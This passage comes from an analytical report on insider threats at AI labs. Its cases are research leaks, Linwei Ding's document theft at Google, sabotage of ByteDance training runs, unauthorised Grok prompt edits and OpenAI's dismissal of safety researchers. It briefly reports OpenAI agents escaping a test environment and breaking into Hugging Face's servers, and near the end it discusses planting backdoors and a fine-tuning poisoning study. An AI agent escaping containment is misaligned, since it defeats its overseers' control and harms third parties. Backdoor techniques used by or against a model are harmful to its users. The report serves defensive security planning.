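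A leaked research insight does less damage as it ages, and so does a leaked guard schedule. But the plant can make the schedule worthless overnight by writing a new one, while a lab has to invent something better. In the meantime, a good insight can improve several generations of the recipient's models, whereas a stolen weights file provides only one model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had obtained it before publication would not have gained a working model, but could have made every language model they trained afterwards much more useful.

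### What researchers know about the defences

A researcher can also tell an outsider about the lab's security, and the nuclear category covers this almost unchanged. Most researchers know the controls only as users, but they know which projects matter, who approves access requests, and where their team keeps its work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that researchers may keep copies of code and notes on personal devices, and that documents accumulate in shared workspaces. An outsider would find a colleague's description of those habits useful.

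Labs publish very little about what their researchers know of security, so this picture is an inference from the work they do. If it is roughly right, a researcher who describes the defences is doing what the plant employee did. Somebody else must still use the information to get into a system and move data out, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that real operations usually combine several techniques. That gives the lab time to notice, and if it learns what the researcher disclosed, it can move the files, replace the procedure or withdraw permissions.

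A researcher might reveal both a training method and who guards it in a single conversation. The IAEA would call the researcher passive in either case, but the lab would need to respond to the two disclosures differently. It could repair the damage to its security, but it could only try to find out who knew about the training method and how far the idea had spread.

### Careless talk and elicitation

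Much of what worried RAND's experts involves people who, unlike the researchers described so far, pass on information without realising it. Elicitation is an intelligence technique in which someone steers an apparently innocent conversation towards the information they want. The questioner might pose as a curious colleague at a poster session, or ask on a technical forum. The target enjoys the discussion and may never realise that the questioner was collecting information.

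Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list several reasons why AI researchers are good targets. Their field values openness. They meet competitors and strangers at conferences, and the dinners afterwards lower their guard. They may also be unsure which details are secret, since a technique that one lab protects may resemble one that another has published.

A researcher who falls for elicitation is an unwitting insider. Carelessness is harder to classify. A speaker who leaves a revealing chart in a conference talk becomes an unwitting insider only if an adversary in the audience exploits the mistake. The nuclear scheme works best when an adversary is involved from the start, and many research leaks may begin without one.

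Which defences work depends on whether disclosure is deliberate or careless. Fear of identification cannot deter people who do not know they are giving anything away. Warnings about surveillance will not teach them which details are secret, but clear labels and training might. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend security training and need-to-know sharing at the second of their five security levels, and formal classification of sensitive work at the third.

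Deliberate informants are hard to identify because talk leaves so little evidence. The study includes one countermeasure at the fourth level, a "canary trap", in which a lab plants false details so that a leak can be traced to its source. Usually, each recipient gets a slightly different version. This could make identification more likely, which the IAEA expects to deter passive insiders. It works better for documents than for ideas, because an informant who explains the gist of a method may leave out the planted detail without noticing. It also gives researchers false information that they might build on.

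Compartmentalisation helps prevent both kinds of disclosure by dividing a lab's secrets so that few people know the whole of any important project. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make this the central principle of their scheme, but acknowledge that it can hinder research, since researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. At the scheme's fifth level, nobody could belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, all work on protected insights would take place at approved sites, and the lab would restrict travel and might house staff on site. The experts mostly agreed that such measures would improve security and be very expensive, but disagreed about whether any lab's insights justified the expense.

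### The dismissals at OpenAI

Some researchers have to share information with outsiders as part of their job, as did at least two of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the beginning of October 2026. Nobody has publicly accused any of the three of spying or of helping a competitor. The two sides disagree about whether the researchers handled information properly, and a security team at any lab may have to make the same judgement.

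In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently, and METR published its findings in late August. According to Forlini's (2026) Fortune article, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

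When the Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October, OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. On 9 October the company added that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It denied punishing anyone for raising concerns and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Chan's Associated Press report, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company has not said publicly what information it means or what each person did with it.

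Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies published on 8 October. They wrote that they did not believe they had ever dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. They described the Hugging Face investigation as unprecedented and said internal policies were "being developed in real time". They also wrote that Korbak had made every effort to follow the policies as they stood.

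Balesni's outside work concerned monitorability, the extent to which people can oversee a model by reading the reasoning it writes before answering. He was trying to get several companies to commit to preserving it. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed, discussed the work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. The three also denied leaking a story about a less monitorable model design to The Information, a technology news site. They argued that they had no motive because the story undermined their efforts.

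Wang's account involves access more than disclosure. She said OpenAI told her she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email. According to the letter, the executive's account had been shared with her for recruiting, and she asked IT to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but IT did not. Messages from both accounts appeared in her inbox. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes and again asked IT to remove her access.

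The sharpest disagreement is over the evaluator METR. Korbak said that OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. When OpenAI spoke to Forlini, it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. Korbak and colleagues feared that the company would use the dismissals to justify ending or narrowing METR's work. OpenAI denied abandoning its safety commitments, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). METR is among the embedded assessors that OpenAI announced in November.

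Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI may have had a clear general policy on sensitive information while the detailed rules for an unusual investigation were unfinished. An employee could also act in good faith and still break a rule. Without seeing the policy, the messages and the findings of the internal investigation, nobody outside the company can tell whether the dismissals were justified.

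### Passive insiders and legitimate disclosure

A threat model needs a way to distinguish a passive insider from an employee who shares information for a proper reason. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use authorisation as the test. An insider with legitimate access who transfers an insight to an unauthorised party is acting without authorisation, regardless of their login permissions. The test works well for a researcher who sells a training method but less well for Korbak, because OpenAI itself had brought METR in. The disagreement he describes concerns how he communicated with an approved recipient. To apply the test, a security team would need to know what METR was entitled to receive, in what form and with whose approval.

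The IAEA's definition of an insider adversary also requires intent, so a breach of policy is not enough. OpenAI has publicly accused the three of mishandling information and breaking its trust, which falls short of that definition. A company can have good reasons to dismiss someone who is not an adversary, but if its security team records every breach as an insider threat, it will overestimate how many adversaries it has and may frighten the people whose reports it needs.

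Wang's account shows why monitoring software cannot establish intent. A log might record that an employee opened an executive's message after her need for access had ended. The entry would be the same whether she was snooping or had clicked on the wrong line, so an investigator would have to consider what she did next and whether she really had asked IT to remove the access. The IAEA's advice to make insiders identifiable would not help, since nobody disputes who opened the message.

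Whistleblowing poses a different problem because the person may disclose information that the company would refuse permission to share. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) addresses part of this problem. As enacted in September 2025, it protects employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

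Outside evaluators and journalists are not on that list of recipients. A safety researcher who took such a concern to a manager would be in a much stronger position under SB 53 than one who took it only to METR, even with the same information and motive. Other laws may protect disclosures that SB 53 does not. If an employee sues under SB 53 and shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons.

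It is unclear whether SB 53 covers anything the three researchers did. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues defend themselves by saying they were doing their jobs, and they do not call themselves whistleblowers or invoke the Act. Some politicians have used the word. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to protect the company's whistleblowers.

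The Hugging Face incident also shows why a state might want to hear from employees directly. California sued OpenAI over the incident in November 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped. No court has tested these allegations yet. If they are true, some of the people best placed to warn the authorities would have been insiders with access to sensitive internal information.

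Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat whistleblower protection as a security measure. They list it at their second level, under insider threats and personnel, alongside training and exit procedures. One plausible reason is that an employee with a safe way to report a problem has less reason to send documents to a stranger. But at the fourth level they add publication reviews, social media policies and surveillance for insider risk, all of which could deter a safety researcher from speaking to an outside evaluator, even with permission.

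A lab that wants both secrecy and outside scrutiny has to write down who may tell an evaluator what, and who can approve an exception at short notice. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for rules of this kind so that employees would not have to guess what was allowed. The rules would also help investigators, because bypassing a known, workable channel is much stronger evidence of intent than misreading an unfinished policy.

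## An engineer who copied files: Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, spent almost a year copying files that contained secrets too long to pass on in conversation. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers. Because prosecutors published two indictments and took the case to trial, the public record covers his job, methods and excuses in unusual detail.

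### What Ding took

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI supercomputing centres. Each centre links thousands of chips so that they work as one machine. The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which Google buys, and tensor processing units (TPUs), which it designs. Google trains its Gemini models on these machines and leases part of the capacity to other companies.

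According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding developed software that helped GPUs handle machine learning efficiently. He was authorized to see confidential information about the hardware, the software that managed it and the AI models it supported because his job required it. Google restricted the most sensitive of this material to employees whose work related to it, and Ding was one of them.

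Ding periodically uploaded confidential material to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. He copied the contents of internal documents into new files on his work laptop, then uploaded those files. Prosecutors said this helped him avoid immediate detection.

The government's estimate of how much Ding took grew as the case went on. The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) put it at more than 500 files, and the 2025 version at more than 1,000. By the trial, the government counted 1,255 documents and an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. Prosecutors argued that 105 of the documents contained trade secrets. These covered the design of Google's TPUs, the systems it built from GPUs, the software that coordinates the chips, and a custom network card that moves data quickly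 between machines.

### The companies in China

About three weeks after the first upload, Ding received emails from the chief executive of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a young company that planned to develop software to speed up machine learning on GPUs. According to the emails, Rongshu had offered to make him its chief technology officer for 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800, plus a bonus and shares. Ding spent the following winter in China, where he joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu.

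By the end of May 2023 Ding had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which proposed to build software for managing AI supercomputers. That November he presented it to investors at a Beijing conference run by MiraclePlus, a start-up programme whose affiliate had agreed to take a seven per cent stake. He also sent a company chat group a Zhisuan document that cited experience with Google's computing platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". According to the Department of Justice, he never told Google about either company.

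### How Google found out

On 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account. Google had missed his earlier uploads but detected this one. On 8 December he told a company investigator that he had wanted evidence of his own work and did not intend to leave. He also signed a statement that he had permanently deleted every copy of Google's non-public information. He did not mention the earlier uploads.

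Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, and on 26 December he resigned. Less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the stolen trade secrets to his own computer, according to trial evidence summarised in the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He therefore downloaded them after signing the statement that he no longer had any copies.

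Around 29 December Google learned that Ding had appeared at the Beijing conference as Zhisuan's chief executive. It suspended his network access, locked his laptop remotely and searched his activity history, which revealed the uploads of 2022 and 2023. The oldest were by then 19 months old. Google had the records all along but searched them only after learning about the conference. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January, the day before his flight.

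### The trial

American law protects information as a trade secret only if it is valuable because it is not generally known and if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Ding's lawyers disputed the documents' value. Their technical expert testified that nobody could replicate Google's technology from the documents and that they were worth very little to competitors, according to the daily trial summaries in Law360's *USA v. Ding*. Prosecutors had already questioned a computer science professor from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to show that the technology was non-public and extremely valuable. As evidence of reasonable steps to protect it, they could point to Google's guards, badges, network monitoring, staff training and confidentiality agreements.

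The defence also disputed his intent. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, told the jury that his client "never used them, he never transferred them", and that the government was asking jurors to speculate about plans he had never carried out, as Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* reported. Prosecutors answered with evidence of deceit. An FBI agent testified that Ding had used a fake email account to impersonate a Google vice president he had listed as a business reference.

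After three hours of deliberation, the jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Jurors do not give reasons, so we can't know how much weight they gave each witness. But to convict him of theft, they had to reject the argument that the documents were not trade secrets, and find that he meant to benefit someone other than Google and knew this would harm the company. The theft counts did not require proof that he used or sold anything.

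The espionage counts also required Ding to have intended or known that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controlled. Judge Vince Chhabria had ruled before the trial that the foreign government need not have sponsored the theft. The timing made the prosecution's case harder, because Ding finished the uploads in spring 2023 and the evidence of his interest in working with Chinese state bodies came from that autumn. Prosecutors replied that a jury could infer an earlier plan from what he did later, and they also relied on his December download. Chhabria doubted that someone could steal the same secrets a second time by moving them to another device.

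In August 2026, Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts but left the theft convictions in place. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding intended to give officials any secrets. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding hoped "to make money off the Chinese government".

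On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives the fine as $2,500, but *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives it as $25,000. In October Ding was appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

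That month the State Department also imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three investment entities linked to MiraclePlus. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), the law behind the sanctions covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant trade secret theft. The law does not require anyone to have acted for a government, so the sanctions do not revive the espionage charges.

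### Classifying Ding

Ding was an insider because Google had authorised him to see the information he took. The theft verdict, if it survives the appeal, also makes him an insider adversary, since the jury found that he acted knowingly and meant to benefit someone else. Money is the best-supported motive. Prosecutors told the jury that he acted out of greed, and Chhabria's ruling supports that account.

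Ding was an active insider rather than a passive one, because he copied the files himself and planned to build his own business. A passive insider is defined by giving information to others, and Ding's lawyer said he never passed the documents on. He could still have become an informant later by giving the files to Zhisuan's engineers, but the theft did not depend on that.

Ding was a non-violent insider. Nobody has accused him of using or threatening force, and he relied on stealth and deceit. He hid two outside jobs, gave an investigator a false assurance and signed a false statement.

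The theft was protracted. Ding took 1,255 documents over a little more than 11 months, an average of about 25 a week, although the pace may have varied. He depended on each upload looking like ordinary work.

The public evidence does not show collusion over the copying. Rongshu's emails arrived after the copying had begun. They refer to an offer Rongshu had already made, but prosecutors did not allege that the company asked for Google's files. The acquittal also leaves Ding at OC3, the level on RAND's scale of attackers that includes lone insiders. The Justice Department's statements after the verdict described a theft for China's government, but after Chhabria's ruling, a security planner should treat Ding as an example of what one employee can do without a state's help.

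Ding relied most on access, and did not need to break into anything. There is no sign that he used authority to get the files, by approving a request or giving an order. He feigned authority when he impersonated a vice president to support his business dealings, but that did not get him the documents. His knowledge as an engineer on the system let him judge which documents mattered. He copied them for almost a year without anyone stopping him, either because he knew enough about Google's monitoring or because he was lucky.

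The IAEA assumes that such an insider will risk detection but probably not identification, which fits Ding only in part. He used his own work laptop and personal accounts on a network that logged file transfers, so anyone who searched the right records would identify him at once. He seems to have relied on nobody doing so. Even after Google had traced the December uploads to him, he downloaded the older files. He may have believed, correctly, that Google had not yet found the earlier uploads. He also had a flight out of the country booked for early January, and logs will not deter a thief who expects to leave before anyone reads them.

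### The colleague who scanned his badge

Google's investigators reviewed footage from the entrance to Ding's building and saw another employee scanning Ding's badge on 4, 6 and 8 December 2023, according to the Department of Justice. Ding was in China on all three days, and on 8 December he assured the investigator that he was not leaving Google. The colleague told Google that Ding had asked them to scan the badge occasionally while he was travelling, to make it look as though he was working from his office. Prosecutors did not name the colleague or accuse them of a crime in the indictment.

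This colleague scanned Ding's badge repeatedly and, by their own account, knew this was meant to mislead Google about where Ding was, so "careless" is too mild a description.

Whether the colleague colluded in the theft of trade secrets depends on what they knew about Ding's other activities. They could easily have known nothing about the files or the companies. In that case Ding exploited them, and they were an unwitting insider in the theft, although they knowingly took part in a less serious deception to help a friend avoid trouble over attendance.

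The timing weakly supports this more innocent reading. Ding had finished the main series of uploads seven months before the scans, so the scans could not have helped him make those uploads. But they could have helped him hide his trip to China and keep his job long enough to download the files.

Messages between Ding and the colleague would be the best evidence of whether the colleague was unwitting or colluding. If Ding wrote that he wanted to extend a holiday, the colleague probably did not know about the theft. If he mentioned Zhisuan, the uploads or the investigator's questions, and the colleague kept scanning his badge, collusion is much more likely. Investigators would also want to know whether the colleague received money, shares or a job offer, scanned the badge on earlier trips, or used their own access to fetch documents for him. The colleague's admission to Google is useful, but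 they made it to an employer that had video of them, and it covers only Ding's request.

The episode also shows that badge records identify only the card, since it took a camera to show who was carrying it. Google had an automated alert for an employee whose badge and network login appeared in different places. Prosecutors described this alert in the indictment but did not say whether it went off for Ding.

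### Other infrastructure and platform engineers

Ding's job most resembles that of an ML platform engineer, though much of his work concerned the underlying infrastructure. Such engineers can find it easy to steal information because they must read design documents from several teams. For example, someone who writes software for a chip needs to know how the chip behaves and how it communicates with neighbouring chips. Restricting documents to the people who need them reduces the number of possible thieves, but these engineers could still steal many documents.

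An engineer who copies files from an AI lab also has somewhere to take them. Many companies want to run AI systems on large numbers of chips, and an engineer who has worked on one of the world's biggest installations can raise money on that experience alone. The clearest warning sign in Ding's case was an undisclosed second job. Google may have learned of it by chance or from a tip, but the indictment does not explain how news of the conference reached the company.

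One conviction cannot show how common such theft is. The case may also make engineers look easier to catch than they are. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", and a more careful thief might never have come to court. Ding still removed 1,255 documents, which is not reassuring. Google's controls may have changed since 2023, so the case is evidence of what was possible then.

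The inference is much weaker for model weights. Ding took documents, and prosecutors did not allege that he copied or tried to copy a model. Fourteen thousand pages spread over 11 months would probably fit within RAND's example quota of one gigabyte a month. A large model would not, and nobody can retype it into a note. Ding's success is therefore weak evidence of whether the same engineer could have got weights past a limit on outgoing data. The case also doesn't show that he would have refused to take weights, because he took what suited his business plan, which called for a computing platform.

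Ding's documents were also much further from a working product than stolen weights would be. Someone with Google's chip designs and software specifications would still have to manufacture or buy thousands of chips and write a great deal of code to build a working supercomputer, and Ding's expert doubted that the documents were enough even then. The documents might still save a capable company time and help it avoid mistakes.

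Copied documents can be recovered, unlike secrets that an employee passes on in conversation. If Ding never shared the files, the FBI may have recovered them before any competitor read them, but it could not recover what he had learned in more than four years of working on Google's machines.

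## Staff who altered models: ByteDance and xAI

Ding took documents from Google without disrupting its systems, but two other AI companies have said that someone altered theirs. These cases concern the integrity of a lab's models rather than their secrecy. In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern for interfering with the training of its models. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, twice said that someone had changed its chatbot's instructions without approval.

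### The intern at ByteDance

Tian Keyu, a student, was an intern on a ByteDance research team from 2021 until the company dismissed him in August 2024. That October, Chinese social media posts described a trainee who had planted something like a virus in the company's training system. Fortune (2024) reported claims that the damage was as much as $10 million and that an employee had sat through meetings about the problem while "pretending to be clueless".

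TechNode reported that ByteDance confirmed an intern had maliciously interfered with model training, but denied any effect on its online operations or other commercial projects. The company also said the posts exaggerated in claiming that the incident had affected more than 8,000 chips and cost millions of dollars.

ByteDance gave more detail in an internal notice of 5 November 2024, according to 申妈的朋友圈's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), a Chinese report on Tian's later career. The company wrote that in June and July 2024 Tian, unhappy with how his team allocated resources, had written and altered code to attack a research project's training runs. It informed his university and two industry anti-fraud alliances. Company insiders said ByteDance sued only after Tian repeatedly denied responsibility and blamed another intern. Tian says he never blamed anyone else.

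ByteDance asked a Beijing court for 8 million yuan in damages (about $1.1 million), 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, according to TechNode (2024). Insurance Journal (2024) noted that such a large claim against an intern is unusual in China. Bloomberg saw the ruling and reported that the court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and forfeit his wages, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his wages plus some of ByteDance's legal costs, so it is unclear whether the forfeited wages come on top. The court rejected the larger damages claim and the demand for an apology. ByteDance appealed, and the higher court had not ruled as of mid-October 2026.

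Chinese courts can also treat damage to a model as a crime. In Beijing's first criminal case of this kind, a court sentenced an algorithm engineer surnamed Wang to five years and ten months in prison, according to IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026). He must also pay his company about 204,000 yuan, less than half of what the first court ordered Tian to pay, so the size of an award doesn't reliably indicate how seriously the law will treat such conduct.

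### Ten days or five months

Tian gave his fullest account on a podcast in October 2026, days after reports that investors had put nearly $30 million into his new company. He said another intern had been taking colleagues' computing resources and stopping their programs, and the team's leader had done nothing about it. Tian responded by stopping or stalling that intern's programs about five times over roughly ten days. He admits this was wrong but calls it a "vigilante act", and he denies touching anyone else's experiments or wanting the computing power for himself.

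Former colleagues published a reply of more than 10,000 Chinese characters within 13 hours. 虎嗅网's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, reports that five of them signed it. They allege that the sabotage lasted from March to July 2024 and affected two projects, one of them Goku, a video-generation model that ByteDance considered strategically important. By their account, Tian altered software that the whole team's training depended on and disguised the results as ordinary faults. They also allege that a model he gave colleagues to test, supposedly from his own project, was a publicly available one.

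ByteDance's dates fall between these accounts. The company had the records, but it also had reasons to play down the damage to its reputation. The former colleagues know the projects well, and 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) checked three of the named witnesses and found that two were joint first authors on Goku. But Tian allegedly ruined these colleagues' work, and neither he nor ByteDance had answered their new claims when the article appeared. All sides agree that Tian deliberately interfered with at least one colleague's training runs, but the award for breach of contract does not show how far he went beyond that.

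Chinese media usually call the affair "poisoning", a word Tian rejects. He is right that it is misleading, because poisoning in machine learning normally means tampering with training data, and ByteDance's notice accused him of tampering with code.

### Grok's instructions

xAI's chatbot, Grok, works under a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company writes and the model receives along with a user's question. Changing a system prompt requires no training and can affect every conversation that uses it.

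In February 2025 users noticed a new instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made a change that "they thought would help" without asking anyone to confirm it (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He also said that xAI reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out and that Musk was not involved. Nolan calls the change brief, but its exact duration is unknown because Babuschkin did not say when the employee made it.

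Babuschkin thought the system was "working as it should" because anyone could read the prompt. That openness let outsiders catch the problem, but only after one employee had put an unapproved instruction into a public product.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, for which there is little evidence, when answering unrelated questions. One user had asked about a baseball player's salary, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted. xAI ignored reporters' questions until late the next day, when it explained what had happened.

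In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said the "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made it had "circumvented" the review process for prompt changes. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to add checks to prevent employees from changing prompts without review. It also said it was setting up a 24-hour team to respond to bad answers that automated systems had missed.

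xAI named nobody and gave no motive. Gizmodo observed that the statement strongly suggested an insider without plainly saying that an employee was responsible. CNN reported that the company had blamed a "rogue employee", but in the material that VentureBeat reproduced, only Grok used that phrase, in a reply to a user. A chatbot's description of events inside its developer is not evidence of what happened there.

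Both explanations come from xAI, and blaming one employee makes a company look less bad than blaming its leaders or procedures. A former xAI engineer, Devin Kim, has since sued the company, alleging that it fired him in September 2025 for complaining that it neglected Grok's safety, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). His allegations are unproven and don't show who changed the prompts, but they are a reason to want evidence beyond xAI's own statements about its internal controls.

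In July 2025, two months after xAI announced its new checks, Grok posted antisemitic comments. CBS News' *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot on X, posts antisemitic comments, later deleted* reported that Musk said the model had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI blamed an unauthorised change for the May incident and the model's own behaviour for the July one, but the two might have looked much alike to someone reading the replies. Outsiders usually need the company's records to tell whether an insider caused a chatbot to go wrong.

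### How this differs from nuclear sabotage

The saboteur at Doel 4 wrecked a turbine, and the plant soon knew something serious had happened. A failed training run is much more ambiguous. 虎嗅网 cites Meta's report on training Llama 3, in which 16,384 chips suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. That is about one every three hours, with no suggestion of sabotage. Tian's former colleagues say Goku's training at first broke down every day or two, and later could not run for more than two or three hours. Engineers could easily have blamed the hardware, the data or their own mistakes.

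According to the former colleagues, staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns looking for the fault around the clock, and some began to doubt their own technical judgement. Tian allegedly attended the meetings and adjusted his code as the search progressed. The team had noticed the damage for months without realising that anyone was causing it.

The breakthrough came by chance on 30 July, when a team member found altered code on one machine. The login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used it, and the next day a colleague found suspicious files in Tian's personal folder. Once someone at ByteDance had a reason to check the records, they pointed to a suspect within a day, whereas investigators at Doel concluded almost at once that sabotage was likely but never identified a saboteur.

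A limit on how much data can leave a lab's network would not have helped in any of these cases, because nobody needed to take anything out. Sabotage depends on the power to change something that other people rely on, and formal rank is a poor measure of that power. Tian was an intern, but if his former colleagues are right, he could alter the software underlying one of the company's major projects.

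Tian made a similar distinction when the podcast's host asked whether he had done the same thing as the intern he was punishing. He said no, because that intern had administrator rights and was more open about it, according to 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026). The result was much the same for the person whose program stopped, but the difference in authority and openness matters a great deal to a security team. Even so, administrator rights would not by themselves entitle someone to stop colleagues' work unfairly.

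The staff best placed to make unauthorised changes are therefore ML platform engineers, infrastructure administrators, and product staff who edit a chatbot's instructions or settings. These product staff may never touch the weights or know how the company trains its models, but a sentence they add can reach the public within minutes. Their changes are fairly easy to see and reverse. xAI could remove a few lines of text, whereas a team that discovers altered training software has to work out which earlier results it can still trust.

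xAI's May statement describes the kind of bypass that RAND had urged labs to rule out. Publishing the prompts gives outsiders a chance to object, provided that the published text is the text Grok is using.

### Were they insider adversaries?

Tian fits the IAEA's definition of an insider adversary even by his own account. He knowingly and covertly stopped a colleague's work, which makes him an active non-violent insider. He says he meant to protect his teammates, while ByteDance says he resented how the team shared its resources, but either motive fits the category. However, the category does not distinguish five interruptions to one intern's programs from five months of sabotage against a whole team, and an employer would respond to those very differently.

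His case also complicates the IAEA's assumption that such insiders fear identification. Tian's alleged denials suggest he did fear it, and he says an AI company withdrew a job offer after his dismissal. But he was first author on a paper that won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in December 2024, and the October 2026 investment valued his company at $200 million. When asked, he said the affair had realistically raised his profile. An insider with rare skills may recover from being identified more easily than nuclear planners would expect.

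If Babuschkin's account is true, the xAI employee who changed the prompt in February was trying to help, so they were not an insider adversary. They were not an unwitting insider either, because no adversary was exploiting them. The nuclear categories don't cover a well-meaning employee who breaks a rule, and a nuclear operator would probably treat this as a safety or disciplinary matter. An AI lab should still plan for such employees, because a prompt change has the same effect on users whatever its author intended.

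If a senior manager had approved the February instruction, xAI would have had no unauthorised change to report, but users would have received the same skewed answers. Insider-threat programmes protect an organisation's control over its systems, but do little to protect the public from the people who legitimately hold that control.

The May case is harder to classify. Someone who gets around a review process probably knows they are breaking a rule, which suggests an active non-violent insider. But VentureBeat thought it could have been a political stunt, a disgruntled employee's protest or a failed experiment, and a failed experiment need not involve any wish to do harm. xAI has not published the evidence needed to tell which it was.

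### Changes that nobody notices

People discovered the changes at ByteDance and xAI because something visibly went wrong. A more dangerous insider would alter a model so that it still seems to work normally. One way is to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Until then, the model can pass its tests and do useful work.

Planting a backdoor is the most serious thing an active non-violent insider could do to a lab's integrity. It gives the insider influence over the model that the lab and its customers are using, whereas stealing the weights gives the thief only a copy. The lab may release the compromised model, build later versions on it and let it write or review code before anyone suspects a problem. By then many people may have handled the training data, and the lab may not know which saved version is clean. An insider who expects such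 a long delay has less reason to fear being identified.

Checking the data is difficult. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports experiments with fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Poisoned examples that had little or no effect on their own could produce a backdoor when mixed with clean examples of the same kind. Adding more clean examples to a fixed number of poisoned ones strengthened the effect, although it nearly vanished when all the data was clean.

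The experiments suggest that, at least in fine-tuning, a suspicious batch of data can look harmless when tested by itself and still cause harm when added to the rest, and that plenty of good data may not cancel the effect of a little bad data. They do not show that anyone has attacked a lab this way, and neither ByteDance nor xAI has reported a hidden backdoor. But relying on testing alone is risky, so a lab also needs a reliable record of where its training data came from and who changed it, kept where the people who handle the data cannot alter it.

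## The recording device in OpenAI's conference room

Ding and Tian both used access that their employers had given them. In October 2026 federal prosecutors accused another engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, of seeking access that his job did not give him, to the private conversations of OpenAI's leaders. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and no jury has heard the evidence.

### The complaint

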